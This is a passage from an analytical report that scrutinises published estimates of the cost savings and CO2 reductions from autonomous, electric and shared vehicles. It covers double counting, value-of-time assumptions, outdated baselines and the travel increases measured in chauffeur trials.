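Including congestion, crashes and pollution would probably increase the advantage of the three-revolution scenario, which has far fewer cars on the road. Including the value of time could reverse the order of the other two scenarios. The extra $1 trillion in the two-revolution scenario is about $480 a year for each of the 2.1 billion cars. Fulton and Compostella put the cost of an hour of driving at $15 and an hour as a passenger at half that, so each hour of driving avoided is worth $7.50. An owner would recover the $480 by avoiding about ten minutes of driving a day. Those values are for California, and people with lower incomes would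 need to avoid more driving, but the claim that private autonomous cars cost society more than ordinary ones still depends on giving time no value.

The omission also flatters shared travel, because detours to collect other passengers and waits for buses add nothing to the $8 trillion.

The researchers did not discount future costs either. Economists usually count a dollar saved decades from now as worth less than a dollar today. Discounted to 2017, $5 trillion in 2050 is worth $1.9 trillion at 3% a year and $1.0 trillion at 5%. Discounting matters to a government deciding whether to build railways and bus lanes now, since it would have to pay for them long before most of the savings arrived, though it doesn't affect which scenario is cheapest in 2050.

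The CO2 totals exclude emissions from making vehicles and building roads, which later work by the same group suggests are large. Reich, Fulton and colleagues (2026) found in *Compact Cities Electrified* that manufacturing vehicles would cause nearly half of the remaining emissions in 2050 if most cars were electric. Car sales fall by only 56% in the three-revolution scenario, so including manufacturing would bring the total cut below 85%.

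### A baseline with almost no electric cars

Emissions in the baseline rise from about 3 gigatonnes in 2015 to 4.6 in 2050. Of the 3.9 gigatonnes saved, 1.6 would come from avoiding that growth. The other 2.3 would be a cut of about 77% from the 2015 level.

The weakest part of Fulton and colleagues' baseline is the assumption that existing policies would not lift electric cars above the 1–2% of sales they had in 2017. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, made up 25% of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. Autonomy contributed almost nothing to this growth. The IEA expects the share to reach 28% in 2026 and about half by 2035, without any new policies.

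A baseline made today would therefore already include much of the claimed saving. Electrification accounts for nearly all of the 2.9-gigatonne difference between the baseline and the two-revolution scenario. A rough test is to assume that the saving grows in proportion to the electric share of the fleet, and that a fully electric fleet would save all 2.9 gigatonnes.

| Electric share of the baseline fleet in 2050 | Baseline CO2 | Saving from three revolutions | Cut |
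|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (the 2017 assumption) | 4.6 gigatonnes | 3.9 gigatonnes | 85% |
| 25% | 3.9 gigatonnes | 3.2 gigatonnes | 82% |
| 50% | 3.2 gigatonnes | 2.5 gigatonnes | 78% |
| 75% | 2.4 gigatonnes | 1.7 gigatonnes | 71% |

If electric cars reach half of sales in 2035 and stay there, about half of the fleet will be electric by 2050. The baseline would then already include about 1.5 of the 3.9 gigatonnes of CO2 savings. The remaining saving would be more than a third smaller, but the percentage cut could stay close to 80% because baseline emissions would also be lower.

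The IEA's own projections provide a separate check. Under current policies, the IEA expects electric vehicles of all kinds to avoid 1.2 to 1.4 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases in 2035, after subtracting emissions from generating their electricity. Cars and other light vehicles account for about 80% of the oil that electric vehicles replace. In the 2017 study, about two thirds of the world's cars were in urban areas. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 0.7 gigatonnes for urban cars, which is nearly a fifth of the 3.9 gigatonnes, 15 years before the study's date of 2050.

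A more electric baseline would change the $5 trillion saving much less, because rapid electrification costs about the same as the baseline in the 2021 study. The financial saving depends far more on the forecast of 2.1 billion cars. If congestion or high prices stopped people from buying a quarter of those cars, and spending fell by a quarter, the baseline would cost about $9.8 trillion and the saving would fall from $5 trillion to less than $2 trillion. This is an extreme case, because people without cars would still spend money on other transport, but it shows how much of the saving comes from avoiding growth that might not happen.

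### Figures that do not match

The 2017 study and its publicity disagree in several places:

- **The grid.** One passage has the CO2 per unit of electricity falling by about 50% between 2015 and 2050, and another by 40%. Emissions from electricity would be 20% higher in the second case. That could add at most 0.3 gigatonnes to the two-revolution scenario and 0.1 to the three-revolution scenario.
- **The load factor.** The text gives an increase of 30–40%, which matches the American rise from 1.3 to 1.8. A table of assumptions gives "up to 50%". The first would reduce energy per passenger by 23–29%, and the second by 33%.
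- **The cost of two revolutions.** The study describes some savings compared with the baseline, "mostly offset" by dearer cars and extra travel, which implies a small net saving. In the press release, the scenario costs $1 trillion more. Rounding could shrink that gap to nothing, but could not turn it into a saving.
- **Car travel.** The summary has car travel falling by "well over half" from the baseline. It also has car travel at half the two-revolution level, which would be only about 43% below the baseline if driving rises by 15%.
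- **The scope of the 80%.** ITDP's press release applies the cut to "all transportation sources around the globe". The study covers only passenger travel in cities, as UC Davis' *You Say You Want a Transportation Revolution?*, the university's own release, correctly states.

None of these disagreements changes how the scenarios rank by CO2. The disagreement about cost matters most, because someone who reads only the study could conclude that electric autonomous cars would save money even if nobody shared them.

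### Later versions without autonomous cars

The group has since dropped autonomy from its work. Fulton and colleagues explained in 2021 that the industry's expectations had become "more conservative" and that they wanted to avoid guessing how quickly the technology would spread. They also raised electric cars' share of sales in the baseline to about 10% by 2050, a level that actual sales passed long before 2025.

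Their newest study covers Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and the United States. Reich and colleagues again left out autonomous cars, for the same reason. They call the work an outlook, not a forecast. They also examined the growing size of cars, which the earlier studies had not modelled in detail. If governments combined electrification and smaller cars with a shift to public transport, cycling and walking, these six countries would emit 1.2 gigatonnes less per year in 2050, a cut of more than two thirds.

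They would also save about $4 trillion a year. Electrification and smaller cars each save some money, but only the shift away from cars reduces the total substantially. This agrees with the 2017 result, partly because the researchers reused most of their earlier cost figures. The newer totals therefore do not independently confirm the $5 trillion.

The group now projects much lower emissions in its baseline than it did in 2017. If 1.2 gigatonnes is more than two thirds of the total, the six countries would emit less than 1.8 gigatonnes in the new baseline, including emissions from making vehicles and building infrastructure. In the 2017 baseline, the United States, China and India alone emitted 1.9 gigatonnes from driving. Better travel data and the spread of electric cars may explain some of the difference.

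## What do the other trillion-dollar estimates count?

The Rocky Mountain Institute's $1 trillion and the Three Revolutions study's $5 trillion are both estimates of how much less people would spend on getting around. Other well-known totals include things that have no price, such as time spent bored at the wheel, and money that people would spend in any case, such as freight bills. Because these totals measure different things, adding them together makes no sense, and a larger one is not necessarily more optimistic.

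Four kinds of money appear in them:

- A resource saving is fuel, steel or work that society no longer needs to use. If cars crash less often, mechanics and surgeons can do something else.
- A transfer moves money from one group to another. If drivers stop speeding, they keep what they would have paid in fines, and the city loses the same amount.
- Revenue is what customers pay a company. Much of it covers the company's costs, and some replaces what the same customers used to pay someone else.
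- A value put on time or lives is an estimate of what people would pay for an easier journey or a smaller risk of death. The benefit is real, but nobody receives it as cash.

### Morgan Stanley's $1.3 trillion

In 2013 analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the United States would save about $1.3 trillion a year if every vehicle drove itself. Gardner Web's *Forecast* breaks this down into $645 billion in extra productivity, $488 billion in avoided crash costs and $169 billion in fuel. The analysts put the worldwide saving at $5.6 trillion. The American saving was about 8% of the country's GDP, and 8% of a $70 trillion world economy is $5.6 trillion, so they may have applied the American percentage to the whole world. That would overstate the saving in countries where few people drive.

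The bank's research department wrote the report for investors, relying mainly on brainstorming sessions with car industry executives. It called the savings "very rough". It expected fully autonomous cars to go on sale between 2018 and 2022 and to take roughly 20 more years to replace all other cars, so the full $1.3 trillion would not arrive until about 2040. Adam Jonas, the bank's car analyst, gave an earlier date when he wrote about Tesla, with a chart that, according to Business Insider, suggested a driverless "utopia" could arrive by 2026. His later slides (Jonas 2018, in *Energy Implications of Autonomous Vehicles*) disclose that the bank had earned investment-banking fees from Tesla, Ford and General Motors in the previous year.

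### What is an hour in the car worth?

Half of Morgan Stanley's total is productivity, so it depends heavily on the value given to each hour that someone no longer spends driving. MIT Technology Review's *Can We Put a Price on Autonomous Driving* (2014) values this time at about $1.2 trillion a year by multiplying 210 million American drivers by 465 hours a year and by $12 an hour.

Other researchers use very different hourly values. Fagnant and Kockelman (2015), in *Preparing a nation for autonomous vehicles*, valued an hour of traffic delay at $17 per person, but also tested values as low as $1 for an hour of riding instead of driving. Fulton and Compostella used $7.50 for California. The table applies these values to the same 98 billion hours.

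| Value of one hour | Total for the United States, per year |
|---|---|
| $1 | $98 billion |
| $5 | $488 billion |
| $7.50 | $732 billion |
| $12 | $1,172 billion |
| $17 | $1,660 billion |

The last row overstates the gain. People who avoid an hour of delay can spend that hour at home or at work, but someone in an autonomous car still has to sit through the journey. The passenger gains only the difference between driving for an hour and being driven for an hour. That could be worth a lot to a lawyer who can do billable work in the car, and very little to someone who enjoys driving.

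Jonas did a similar calculation for the whole world. He divided 10 trillion miles by an average speed of 25 miles per hour and multiplied by 1.55 people per car, which gives a little over 600 billion hours a year. He used two values for an hour: $1.80, which is average GDP per person divided by the waking hours in a year, and $10 for car owners. The time is worth $1.1 trillion a year at the lower rate and $6 trillion at the higher one. But more than a third of those hours belong to passengers, who already have their hands free. Drivers account for 400 billion hours, worth $0.7 trillion or $4 trillion at the same rates.

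The value placed on time in the car also affects whether people would buy an autonomous one. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), an earlier version of Fagnant and Kockelman's paper, estimates the return to a buyer who pays $10,000 extra for automation and saves $1 a day on parking. The annual return is 11% if an hour in the car is worth $1, and 28% if it is worth $5.

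MIT Technology Review reaches a total of more than $3 trillion by adding $1.8 trillion for car sharing, assuming that each autonomous car replaces four private ones. The $1.8 trillion works out to $8,700 per driver, nearly as much as AAA's 2012 estimate of the cost of owning and driving a sedan for a year. Shared cars still need fuel, repairs and replacement, so the $8,700 either includes something besides spending on cars or is too high.

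### Benefits at 10%, 50% and 90%

Most of these totals assume that nearly every vehicle in the country is autonomous. Fagnant and Kockelman instead estimated the benefits to the United States at three market shares. The Eno Center, a transport think tank in Washington, published their work through its annual research paper competition.

| Benefit per year | 10% share | 50% share | 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
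| Avoided crashes (economic costs) | $5.5 billion | $48.8 billion | $109.7 billion |
| Less congestion | $16.8 billion | $37.4 billion | $63.0 billion |
| Cheaper parking | $3.2 billion | $15.9 billion | $28.7 billion |
| **Total** | **$25.5 billion** | **$102.2 billion** | **$201.4 billion** |
| Value put on lives and suffering | $12.2 billion | $109.3 billion | $245.7 billion |
| **Total including lives and suffering** | **$37.7 billion** | **$211.5 billion** | **$447.1 billion** |

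At a 10% share, two thirds of the smaller total comes from reduced congestion, because a few cars that brake smoothly help everyone behind them. Crash savings grow much faster because Fagnant and Kockelman assumed the technology would improve as it spread, so an autonomous car would have 50% fewer crashes than an ordinary one at a 10% share and 90% fewer at a 90% share. Crash savings therefore rise twentyfold while the market share rises ninefold, and dividing the 90% figure by nine would greatly overstate the benefit at a 10% share.

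Their $201 billion is less than a sixth of Morgan Stanley's figure, mainly because they valued time savings only when journeys became shorter and put no value on being driven instead of driving. They also left out the benefits to people who cannot drive and the losses of taxi and lorry drivers who would be out of work.

The table's parking savings seem to be out of date. The 2013 version has 115 million autonomous vehicles at a 90% share and the 2015 version has 65 million, but the dollar figures are the same. At $250 per vehicle, 65 million vehicles would save $16 billion on parking, not the $28.7 billion listed.

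### The price of a crash

Fagnant and Kockelman's two totals differ only in how they value crashes. The lower total counts only the economic cost of crashes, such as repairs, medical care and lost work. The higher total adds what people would pay to avoid pain and the risk of death, using values that the US Department of Transportation recommends. At a 90% market share, 21,700 fewer people would die each year, and the value put on lives and suffering makes up more than half of the higher total of $447 billion.

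The same choice probably explains why Morgan Stanley's crash figure is so high. Fagnant and Kockelman put the economic cost of all American crashes at $277 billion a year. Morgan Stanley's saving of $488 billion is far larger, so its analysts must have included a value for lives and injuries or used much higher costs.

Later estimates vary just as widely. The economist Montgomery (2018), writing for Securing America's Future Energy, a group that campaigns against dependence on oil, valued the reduction in accidents at $118–503 billion a year. He also estimated benefits of $182–219 billion from better use of time in the car, $90–296 billion from lorries, $71 billion from reduced congestion, $13–58 billion for energy security and the environment, and up to $11 billion from taxis. These figures add up to between $478 billion and $1.16 trillion, but Montgomery reduced the total to $275–800 billion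 after removing double counting.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Innovation Highway* (2023), from the country's largest business lobby, estimates crash savings of $38 billion to $75 billion when a quarter of vehicles are autonomous. Interpolating between Fagnant and Kockelman's estimates for 10% and 50% market share gives savings of about $22 billion in economic costs, or $70 billion with lives and suffering included. The two sources roughly agree if the $70 billion figure is used.

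### Adding up the industries

Clements and Kockelman, in *Economic Effects of Automated Vehicles* (2017), went through 13 American industries and estimated how much each would gain or lose. Lewis Clements was an undergraduate research assistant at the University of Texas at Austin, and their preprint names no sponsor. They arrived at $1.2 trillion a year, or about $3,800 per American:

- $418 billion from changes in the 13 industries
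- $448 billion from productivity
- $488 billion from fewer collisions, which they took from Morgan Stanley
- minus $138 billion that they had counted under both collisions and industries

The $418 billion estimate is seriously flawed because Clements and Kockelman counted both losses and gains in industry revenue as benefits to society. They reasoned that customers save money when an industry loses revenue, but they didn't count revenue gains as a cost to customers. Sorting their figures by what customers would spend gives a different result.

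| Customers spend less on | | Customers spend more on | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | $108 billion | Land development | $45 billion |
| Freight | $100 billion | Cars | $42 billion |
| Taxis and public transport | $27 billion | Electronics and software | $26 billion |
| Car repairs | $15 billion | Digital media | $14 billion |
| Medical care | $12 billion | Fuel | $14 billion |
| Roads, fines and lawyers | $16 billion | | |
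| **Total** | **$278 billion** | **Total** | **$141 billion** |

(They listed freight as a gain for the industry, but the $100 billion is the low end of a McKinsey estimate that consists mostly of drivers' wages saved.)

If lower spending is a benefit, higher spending is a cost, and the net saving is $137 billion. Subtracting the $138 billion overlap leaves about zero. This is a little harsh, because people who spend more on films and cars get something they want in return. But their benefit is only what the films and cars are worth to them beyond the price, which Clements and Kockelman did not estimate. The problem is clearest with fuel. Clements and Kockelman counted a $14 billion increase in fuel spending as a benefit, while Morgan Stanley counted a $169 billion decrease as a benefit.

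A bigger problem is the source of the productivity figure, which Clements and Kockelman took from a 2014 Forbes article by Peter Diamandis. He wrote that autonomous vehicles at a 90% share would save over 2.7 billion hours of commuting, worth $447.1 billion, or about $160 an hour. For the same share, Fagnant and Kockelman estimated 2.77 billion hours saved and $447.1 billion in total benefits. Diamandis almost certainly took both numbers from the Eno Center's version of their study and mistook the total for the value of the time. Clements and Kockelman then cited the total as a productivity gain, although Kockelman had co-written the study it came from.

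About $355 billion of that "productivity" is therefore savings from avoided crashes, which the paper counts again in the $488 billion from Morgan Stanley. Replacing the $448 billion with the $63 billion that Fagnant and Kockelman gave for congestion reduces the $1.2 trillion to about $830 billion. Treating changes in spending consistently as well leaves about $550 billion, nearly all of it Morgan Stanley's crash figure.

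### Who gets the driver's wages?

Lost wages and insurance premiums are harder to classify because each is partly a resource saving and partly a transfer. Morgan Stanley also estimated that autonomous lorries would save the freight industry $168 billion a year. According to Transport Topics' *Trucking May Save $168 Billion Annually With Driverless Vehicles, Report Concludes* (2014), $70 billion of this is labour. The Eno Center for Transportation counted 1.6 million American lorry drivers, so the labour saving is about $44,000 per driver, perhaps a full year's pay.

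Suppose a haulier stops paying a driver $44,000 and the driver finds another job at 70% of the old wage, or about $31,000:

1. The haulier and its customers gain $44,000.
2. The driver loses $13,000.
3. The country gains $31,000, the value of the driver's new work.

If every driver did the same, $49 billion of the $70 billion would be a resource saving and $21 billion would be a transfer from drivers to hauliers and their customers. If the drivers never worked again, nearly all of the $70 billion would be a transfer, and the only gain to the country would be the drivers' free time. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on what work the drivers can find.

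Clements and Kockelman expected Americans to pay $108 billion a year less in car insurance premiums, a fall of 60%. Much of a premium pays for repairs and treatment after crashes. Avoiding crashes saves society those resources, but adding lower premiums to an estimate that already includes avoided crashes counts the saving twice. Clements and Kockelman therefore deducted the $108 billion as part of their overlap. The part of the premium that would have been the insurer's profit is a transfer to motorists.

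Premiums can also fall without any saving. Morgan Stanley's *AI Is Coming to Your Steering Wheel* notes that liability could shift from drivers to fleets or technology companies. If a carmaker takes over $500 of a motorist's insurance costs and adds $500 to the price of using the car, the insurance industry loses revenue and the motorist is no better off.

### The $7 trillion passenger economy

The largest of these totals is a forecast of sales. In 2017 the chipmaker Intel, which hoped to supply the computers for autonomous vehicles, hired the research firm Strategy Analytics to "validate the hypothesis" that they had "massive economic potential". Lanctot (2017), in *Accelerating the Future*, duly found a "passenger economy" worth $7 trillion worldwide in 2050, assuming that Level 5 vehicles would make up nearly half of vehicle sales by then. It has three parts:

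- $3.7 trillion that consumers pay for rides and other mobility services
- $3.0 trillion that businesses pay, mostly for haulage and deliveries
- $0.2 trillion from new services, such as mobile clinics and restaurants

Lanctot's method section limits the $7 trillion forecast to revenue from services, although his introduction defines the passenger economy to include savings of time and resources. Morris (2017) followed that definition in *Driverless Cars Will Be Part of a $7 Trillion Market by 2050*, telling readers of Fortune that the sum covered "economic activity and new efficiencies". Lanctot estimated the social benefits separately. He expected lower accident costs to save $234 billion over a decade, or about $23 billion a year, which is a third of 1% of $7 trillion. He also expected autonomous vehicles to save 585,000 lives in that decade, but did not assign them a dollar value.

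Much of the revenue would exist without autonomous vehicles. Long-haul transport accounts for $2.6 trillion of it, because Lanctot assumed that autonomous lorries would take about half of the world market. Customers already pay hauliers to move goods, so not all of that revenue would be a new benefit of replacing the driver. Most of the consumer revenue likewise replaces money people now spend on their own cars, taxis and buses.

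Revenue can even fall as customers benefit more. Jonas estimated a $10 trillion market by multiplying the world's 10 trillion miles by $1 a mile. On another slide, he showed the cost of a mile falling from $1 in a privately owned car to 20 cents in a shared one. At 20 cents, the same miles would bring in only $2 trillion, and travellers would save $8 trillion. Even at 32 trillion miles, his projection for 2040, the market would be worth $6.4 trillion.

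The British government's figure of £42 billion by 2035 is also the size of a market. The Connected Places Catapult, a state-backed innovation centre, forecast it for the government as the value of connected and autonomous vehicles and their technology in the United Kingdom. If someone buys an autonomous car for £35,000 instead of an ordinary one for £30,000, the autonomous vehicle market grows by £35,000, but total spending on cars rises by only £5,000. Ministers used the figure, together with a forecast of 38,000 jobs, to promote the law that became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and makes companies, not the person in the driving seat, responsible for how they drive, which could be worthwhile even if the market turned out to be much smaller.

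## Would autonomous cars cut carbon if people travelled more?

Autonomous petrol cars could easily emit more CO2 than the cars they replace, because extra travel might use more fuel than automated driving saves. Autonomous electric cars would emit far less than today's petrol cars even if people travelled much more, but mainly because they are electric. Estimates of how full automation would change fuel use range from a fall of more than 60% to a tripling. The outcome depends on how far people travel, how large their cars are and how often the cars drive empty.

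### Four factors

The arithmetic behind the savings claims can be written as a single identity with four factors:

CO2 = passenger-miles × vehicle-miles per passenger-mile × energy per vehicle-mile × CO2 per unit of energy

The identity is true by definition, so people who disagree about the result must disagree about at least one of the factors. Autonomy affects them in different ways:

- **Passenger-miles** would probably rise as travel became easier, although paying for each trip might restrain some people.
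- **Vehicle-miles per passenger-mile** fall if strangers pool rides and rise if cars drive around empty.
- **Energy per vehicle-mile** falls with smoother driving and smaller cars. Higher speeds, roomier cabins and onboard computers raise it.
- **CO2 per unit of energy** depends mostly on the choice between petrol and electricity, and on the power stations. Autonomy helps only if it speeds up the switch to electric cars.

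Because the factors multiply, a 20% fall in one and a 25% rise in another cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

### From half to double

Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016), in *Help or hindrance?*, estimated how automation could change the energy that American road vehicles use. They assumed that nearly every vehicle was automated, took 2050 as their reference year and left the choice of fuel out of the calculation. These are their ranges for cars:

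| Mechanism | Change in energy use | What the larger figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Less congestion | 0 to −4% | No congestion at all |
| Smoother driving | 0 to −20% | Software sustains the savings that trained drivers achieve at first |
| Driving close together to cut drag | −3% to −25% | Long convoys on 55% of all miles |
| Gentler acceleration | −5% to −23% | Cars accelerate as slowly as in 1982 |
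| Fewer crashes | −5.5% to −23% | Everyone accepts a compact car without heavy safety equipment |
| Matching the car to the trip | −21% to −45% | People who travel alone use new one-person cars |
| Faster motorway driving | +7% to +22% | German autobahn speeds on 55% of all miles |
| More comfort and equipment | 0 to +11% | Cars gain an extra 240 kilograms |
| Cheaper travel | +4% to +60% | Time in the car costs people far less |
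| New users | +2% to +10% | Older people drive as much as people of 62 |
| Paying per trip | 0 to −20% | Owners cut back as much as members of car clubs did |

Wadud and his co-authors combined these mechanisms into four scenarios. Multiplying the factors they published for cars gives these results:

| Scenario | Car travel | Energy per mile | Total energy for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | +67% | −77% | −61% |
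| Driver assistance only | +11% | −18% | −9% |
| Nearly all effects strong | +68% | −69% | −49% |
| Worst case | +65% | +32% | +118% |

With lorries included, they report a fall of about 45% in the best case and more than a doubling in the worst.

Car travel grows by about two thirds in both the best and worst cases, although the paper describes the best-case increase as slight. Travel grows partly because efficient cars are cheap to run, which encourages people to drive more. Leiby told Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where he works, that the efficiency gains "overwhelm" if travel doesn't increase much. By his team's figures, the gains can also outweigh a large increase in travel, but only if energy use per mile falls by about three quarters.

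That fall depends heavily on people accepting small, slow cars. Without matching cars to trips, such as by using one-person cars, the best-case saving for cars shrinks from 61% to about 30%. If acceleration also keeps improving as it has since the 1980s, the saving falls to about 9%. Carmakers could sell small cars with weak engines today, but many buyers would not want them. People might accept them more readily in a robotaxi fleet.

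The published results for the third scenario don't match its inputs. Wadud and colleagues report that strong effects raising and lowering energy use leave it essentially unchanged, but applying their multipliers cuts car energy use by about half.

The second scenario may be the most useful for policy. Driver assistance can already save some fuel by smoothing out braking and acceleration, while the largest increases in travel, which are the main risk, require cars that drive themselves. Wadud and colleagues suggest that governments should focus less on speeding up full automation and more on directing automation towards socially useful ends.

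Stephens, Gonder and colleagues (2016), in *Estimated Bounds and Important Factors for Fuel Use and Consumer Costs*, combined the highest and lowest published estimates for petrol cars. They found that driver assistance could raise or lower American fuel use by about 10%. With full automation, fuel use could fall by more than 60% from its level at the time, or triple.

The tripling is hard to believe. Americans would drive 8.8 trillion miles a year instead of 2.8 trillion. With a population of 330 million, passenger-miles would rise from about 40 to about 115 per person per day.

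The largest assumption behind the upper bound is that easier travel would increase driving by 160%. Stephens and colleagues took this figure from an early version of the Wadud paper, which assumed that travellers would respond twice as strongly to lower costs as the final version did. The final version lowered the maximum increase to 60%, which would make the upper bound roughly a doubling of fuel use, close to Wadud's own worst case. *Assessing Energy Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles* also finds a possible threefold increase or decrease, but it too uses published estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm the range.

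### The 90% cut per mile

Stephens and colleagues note that electric cars could push the savings much further. The best-known estimate is the 87–94% cut per mile that Greenblatt and Saxena calculated for small electric taxis in 2030. If a petrol car of 2014 emits 100 units per mile, their figures for other vehicles are roughly:

| Vehicle in 2030 | Emissions per mile |
|---|---|
| Petrol car | 48 |
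| Hybrid car | 34 |
| Full-size electric car | 11–23 |
| Electric taxi matched to the number of passengers | 6–13 |

The ranges come from three assumptions about how much the carbon intensity of American electricity falls between 2014 and 2030: 8.5% in a government projection, 30% under a rule the government had proposed, and 55% if the whole country follows California. The choice of grid affects emissions about as much as the choice of car. A full-size electric car on the cleanest grid (11) emits slightly less than a small taxi on the dirtiest grid (13).

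Greenblatt and Saxena based the taxi's size on a travel survey, in which 62% of car miles involved one person and 25% involved two. They simulated narrow electric cars for these trips and larger cars for the rest. On average, the taxis used 55% as much energy as ordinary electric cars.

Berkeley Lab attributes almost half of the saving to this matching, but that share depends on the order in which the savings are counted. Shrinking the petrol car first would save about 45 units, roughly half of the total, while shrinking a car that is already electric would save only 5 to 10.

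Greenblatt and Saxena also tested what would happen if more travel, higher speeds and larger vehicles together increased energy use fivefold. The taxis would still emit 38–69% less than petrol cars of 2014. They reported that emissions could be up to 8% lower than those of 2030 hybrids on the cleanest grid. On the dirtiest grid, multiplying their figures by five gives emissions about 85% higher than the hybrids'.

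They estimated that replacing 10% of American car miles with small electric taxis would save 65–75 million tonnes of CO2 a year. At the same saving per mile, replacing all of them would save 650–750 million tonnes. Even with the most quoted cut per mile, the total is therefore less than the billion tonnes that the Rocky Mountain Institute claimed for the United States.

Uber (2017) attached the paper to an email to a European Commission official and wrote that self-driving and electric technology together could cut emissions per vehicle mile by more than 90%. Uber did not mention that the calculation also assumed small vehicles and cleaner electricity. Emissions per vehicle mile also don't account for miles driven without a passenger. If a taxi carries a passenger for only 54% of its miles, as Waymo's did in California, 6–13 units of emissions per vehicle mile become 11–24 per occupied mile.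 That is still a cut of at least three quarters, but no better than a private electric car that never drives empty.

### How much more would people travel?

One way to estimate the increase is to ask how much cheaper travel would become. Wadud and colleagues put the full cost of driving an American car at 72 cents a kilometre, or $1.16 a mile. About 50 cents of that is the value of the driver's time. They then applied this rule:

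new travel ÷ old travel = (new cost ÷ old cost)^elasticity

The elasticity measures how strongly people respond to cost. With an elasticity of −1, halving the cost doubles travel, and with −2, travel quadruples. Wadud and colleagues cite long-run estimates of −1 to −2.3 for cars. The next table assumes that insurance becomes 80% cheaper and other costs stay the same.

| Fall in the cost of time | Extra travel at −1 | Extra travel at −2 |
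|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 50% | 38% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 182% |

Nobody had measured how much less people would mind an hour in an autonomous car, so Wadud and colleagues had to assume these reductions. The elasticities are less reliable here because they were estimated from much smaller changes in cost. The researchers also assumed that autonomous cars would cost no more to buy than other cars. If automation added $10,000 to the price of a car that lasts 165,000 miles, the extra cost would be 6 cents a mile, which would cancel most of the insurance saving.

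A more direct approach is to give people something like an autonomous car and see what they do. For *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) hired chauffeurs for 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area, giving each household 60 hours of service within a week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and could run errands or take the car home empty. The researchers tracked travel during that week and the weeks before and after. Miles driven by the chauffeured car rose by 82%.

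That trial was small and did not track every car in each household. If a family leaves its second car at home and uses the chauffeured one instead, the chauffeured car's mileage rises without any increase in total driving. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger trial near Sacramento, with 43 households and trackers on all their cars. Thirty-four households had a chauffeur for one week and nine had one for two weeks.

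Total driving rose by 60%. Mileage in the chauffeured cars rose by 114%, while mileage in the households' other cars fell by 53%. Empty trips accounted for nearly half of the extra miles, mostly when chauffeurs went to pick people up or took the car home. The study's summary gives a figure of over half, but that also includes lifts for children, relatives and friends. Without the empty trips, driving still rose by 33%.

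The response varied widely:

| Group | Increase in driving | Increase without empty trips |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 121% | 101% |
| Households that often walked, cycled or took transit | 102% | 68% |
| Households that relied on cars | 27% | 7% |
| Families with children | 18% | −10% |

Some of the extra travel was clearly valuable. Driving rose by 700% in one household, where an older person lived with someone who couldn't drive because of a disability. That person had depended on public transport, and the chauffeur halved their one-hour commute. Making such trips easier is much of the reason for building autonomous cars, and counting them only as extra carbon would leave out that benefit.

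The 60% figure may be too high. Participants paid for fuel and parking but not for the chauffeur, and a third said that they had moved activities into the chauffeur week. But the researchers found no significant difference in travel between the weeks before and after, or between those weeks and an earlier survey, which suggests that such shifts had little effect. Long excursions had a larger effect, and leaving out trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region reduces the increase to 44%.

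Other features of the trial could have made the measured increase smaller than the one real autonomous cars would cause. The service was limited to 60 hours a week, and some people avoided late trips because they felt guilty about keeping the chauffeur up. About 70% of participants thought they would have used a real autonomous car more. The trial also lasted only one week, which was too short for anyone to respond by moving farther from work.

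The sample is also unusual. The researchers invited 862 households and recruited 50, seven of which dropped out because of the pandemic. Two thirds of participants said they couldn't wait for autonomous cars. The trial couldn't show what would happen if everyone in Sacramento drove 60% more, because heavier traffic would discourage some of those trips. The result applies to private autonomous cars, and people who pay a robotaxi fare for every trip might travel less.

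Computer models of whole regions usually give smaller increases in travel. Childress and co-authors, whose work Stephens and colleagues review, found increases of 3.6% to 19.6% around Seattle. Gucwa found 4–8% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and only 14.5% when he assumed that time in the car had no cost. Neither model allowed for people moving house or changing jobs. Fulton and colleagues assumed a 15–20% increase for private autonomous cars, which is at the upper end of these results but well below the increase among the Sacramento households.

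Assumptions about sharing can determine whether driving rises or falls. Uber's email quotes a result from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, in which shared autonomous cars drive 37% less than today's traffic. The forum's study of Lisbon, which Harb and colleagues cite, also includes a case in which driving rises by 90%. In that case, the taxis carry one passenger at a time and serve only half of the market.

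### How much extra travel would cancel the saving?

If automation cuts energy use per mile by a fraction s, driving can rise by s ÷ (1 − s) before the saving disappears. For example, if smoother driving cuts a petrol car's energy use per mile by 20%, the top of Wadud and colleagues' range, 25% more driving cancels the saving.

An electric car probably has less to gain from efficient driving, because it already recovers energy when it brakes. In one test that Wadud and colleagues cite, the best possible driving cut a Toyota Prius hybrid's fuel use by only 10%. Driving 11% more would cancel that saving.

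The table compares a car that a person drives 11,000 miles a year with an autonomous car that covers 60% more, as in Sacramento. The petrol car emits 330 grams a mile and the electric car uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile before any saving from automation.

| Car | Human driver, 11,000 miles | Autonomous, 17,600 miles | Extra travel before it matches the human-driven petrol car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 3.63 tonnes | 4.65 tonnes | 25% |
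| Electric, grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour | 1.32 tonnes | 1.90 tonnes | 206% |
| Electric, grid at 100 grams per kilowatt-hour | 0.33 tonnes | 0.48 tonnes | about 1,100% |

On a clean grid, people could travel about twelve times as far before the autonomous electric car emitted as much as the petrol car it replaced. But if it replaces an electric car, travel can still rise by only 11% before emissions increase, however clean the grid is. In that case, a cleaner grid makes any increase smaller in tonnes but doesn't change whether automation raises or lowers emissions.

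The choice of comparison will therefore matter more as electric cars spread. If travel rose by 33% instead of 60%, none of these results would change direction. The autonomous petrol car would emit 3.86 tonnes, 6% more than with a human driver. If travel rose by only 15%, it would emit 8% less than with a human driver. Autonomous petrol cars would therefore cut emissions under the small travel increases in regional models but raise them under the large increases in the chauffeur trial.

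### Power for the computers

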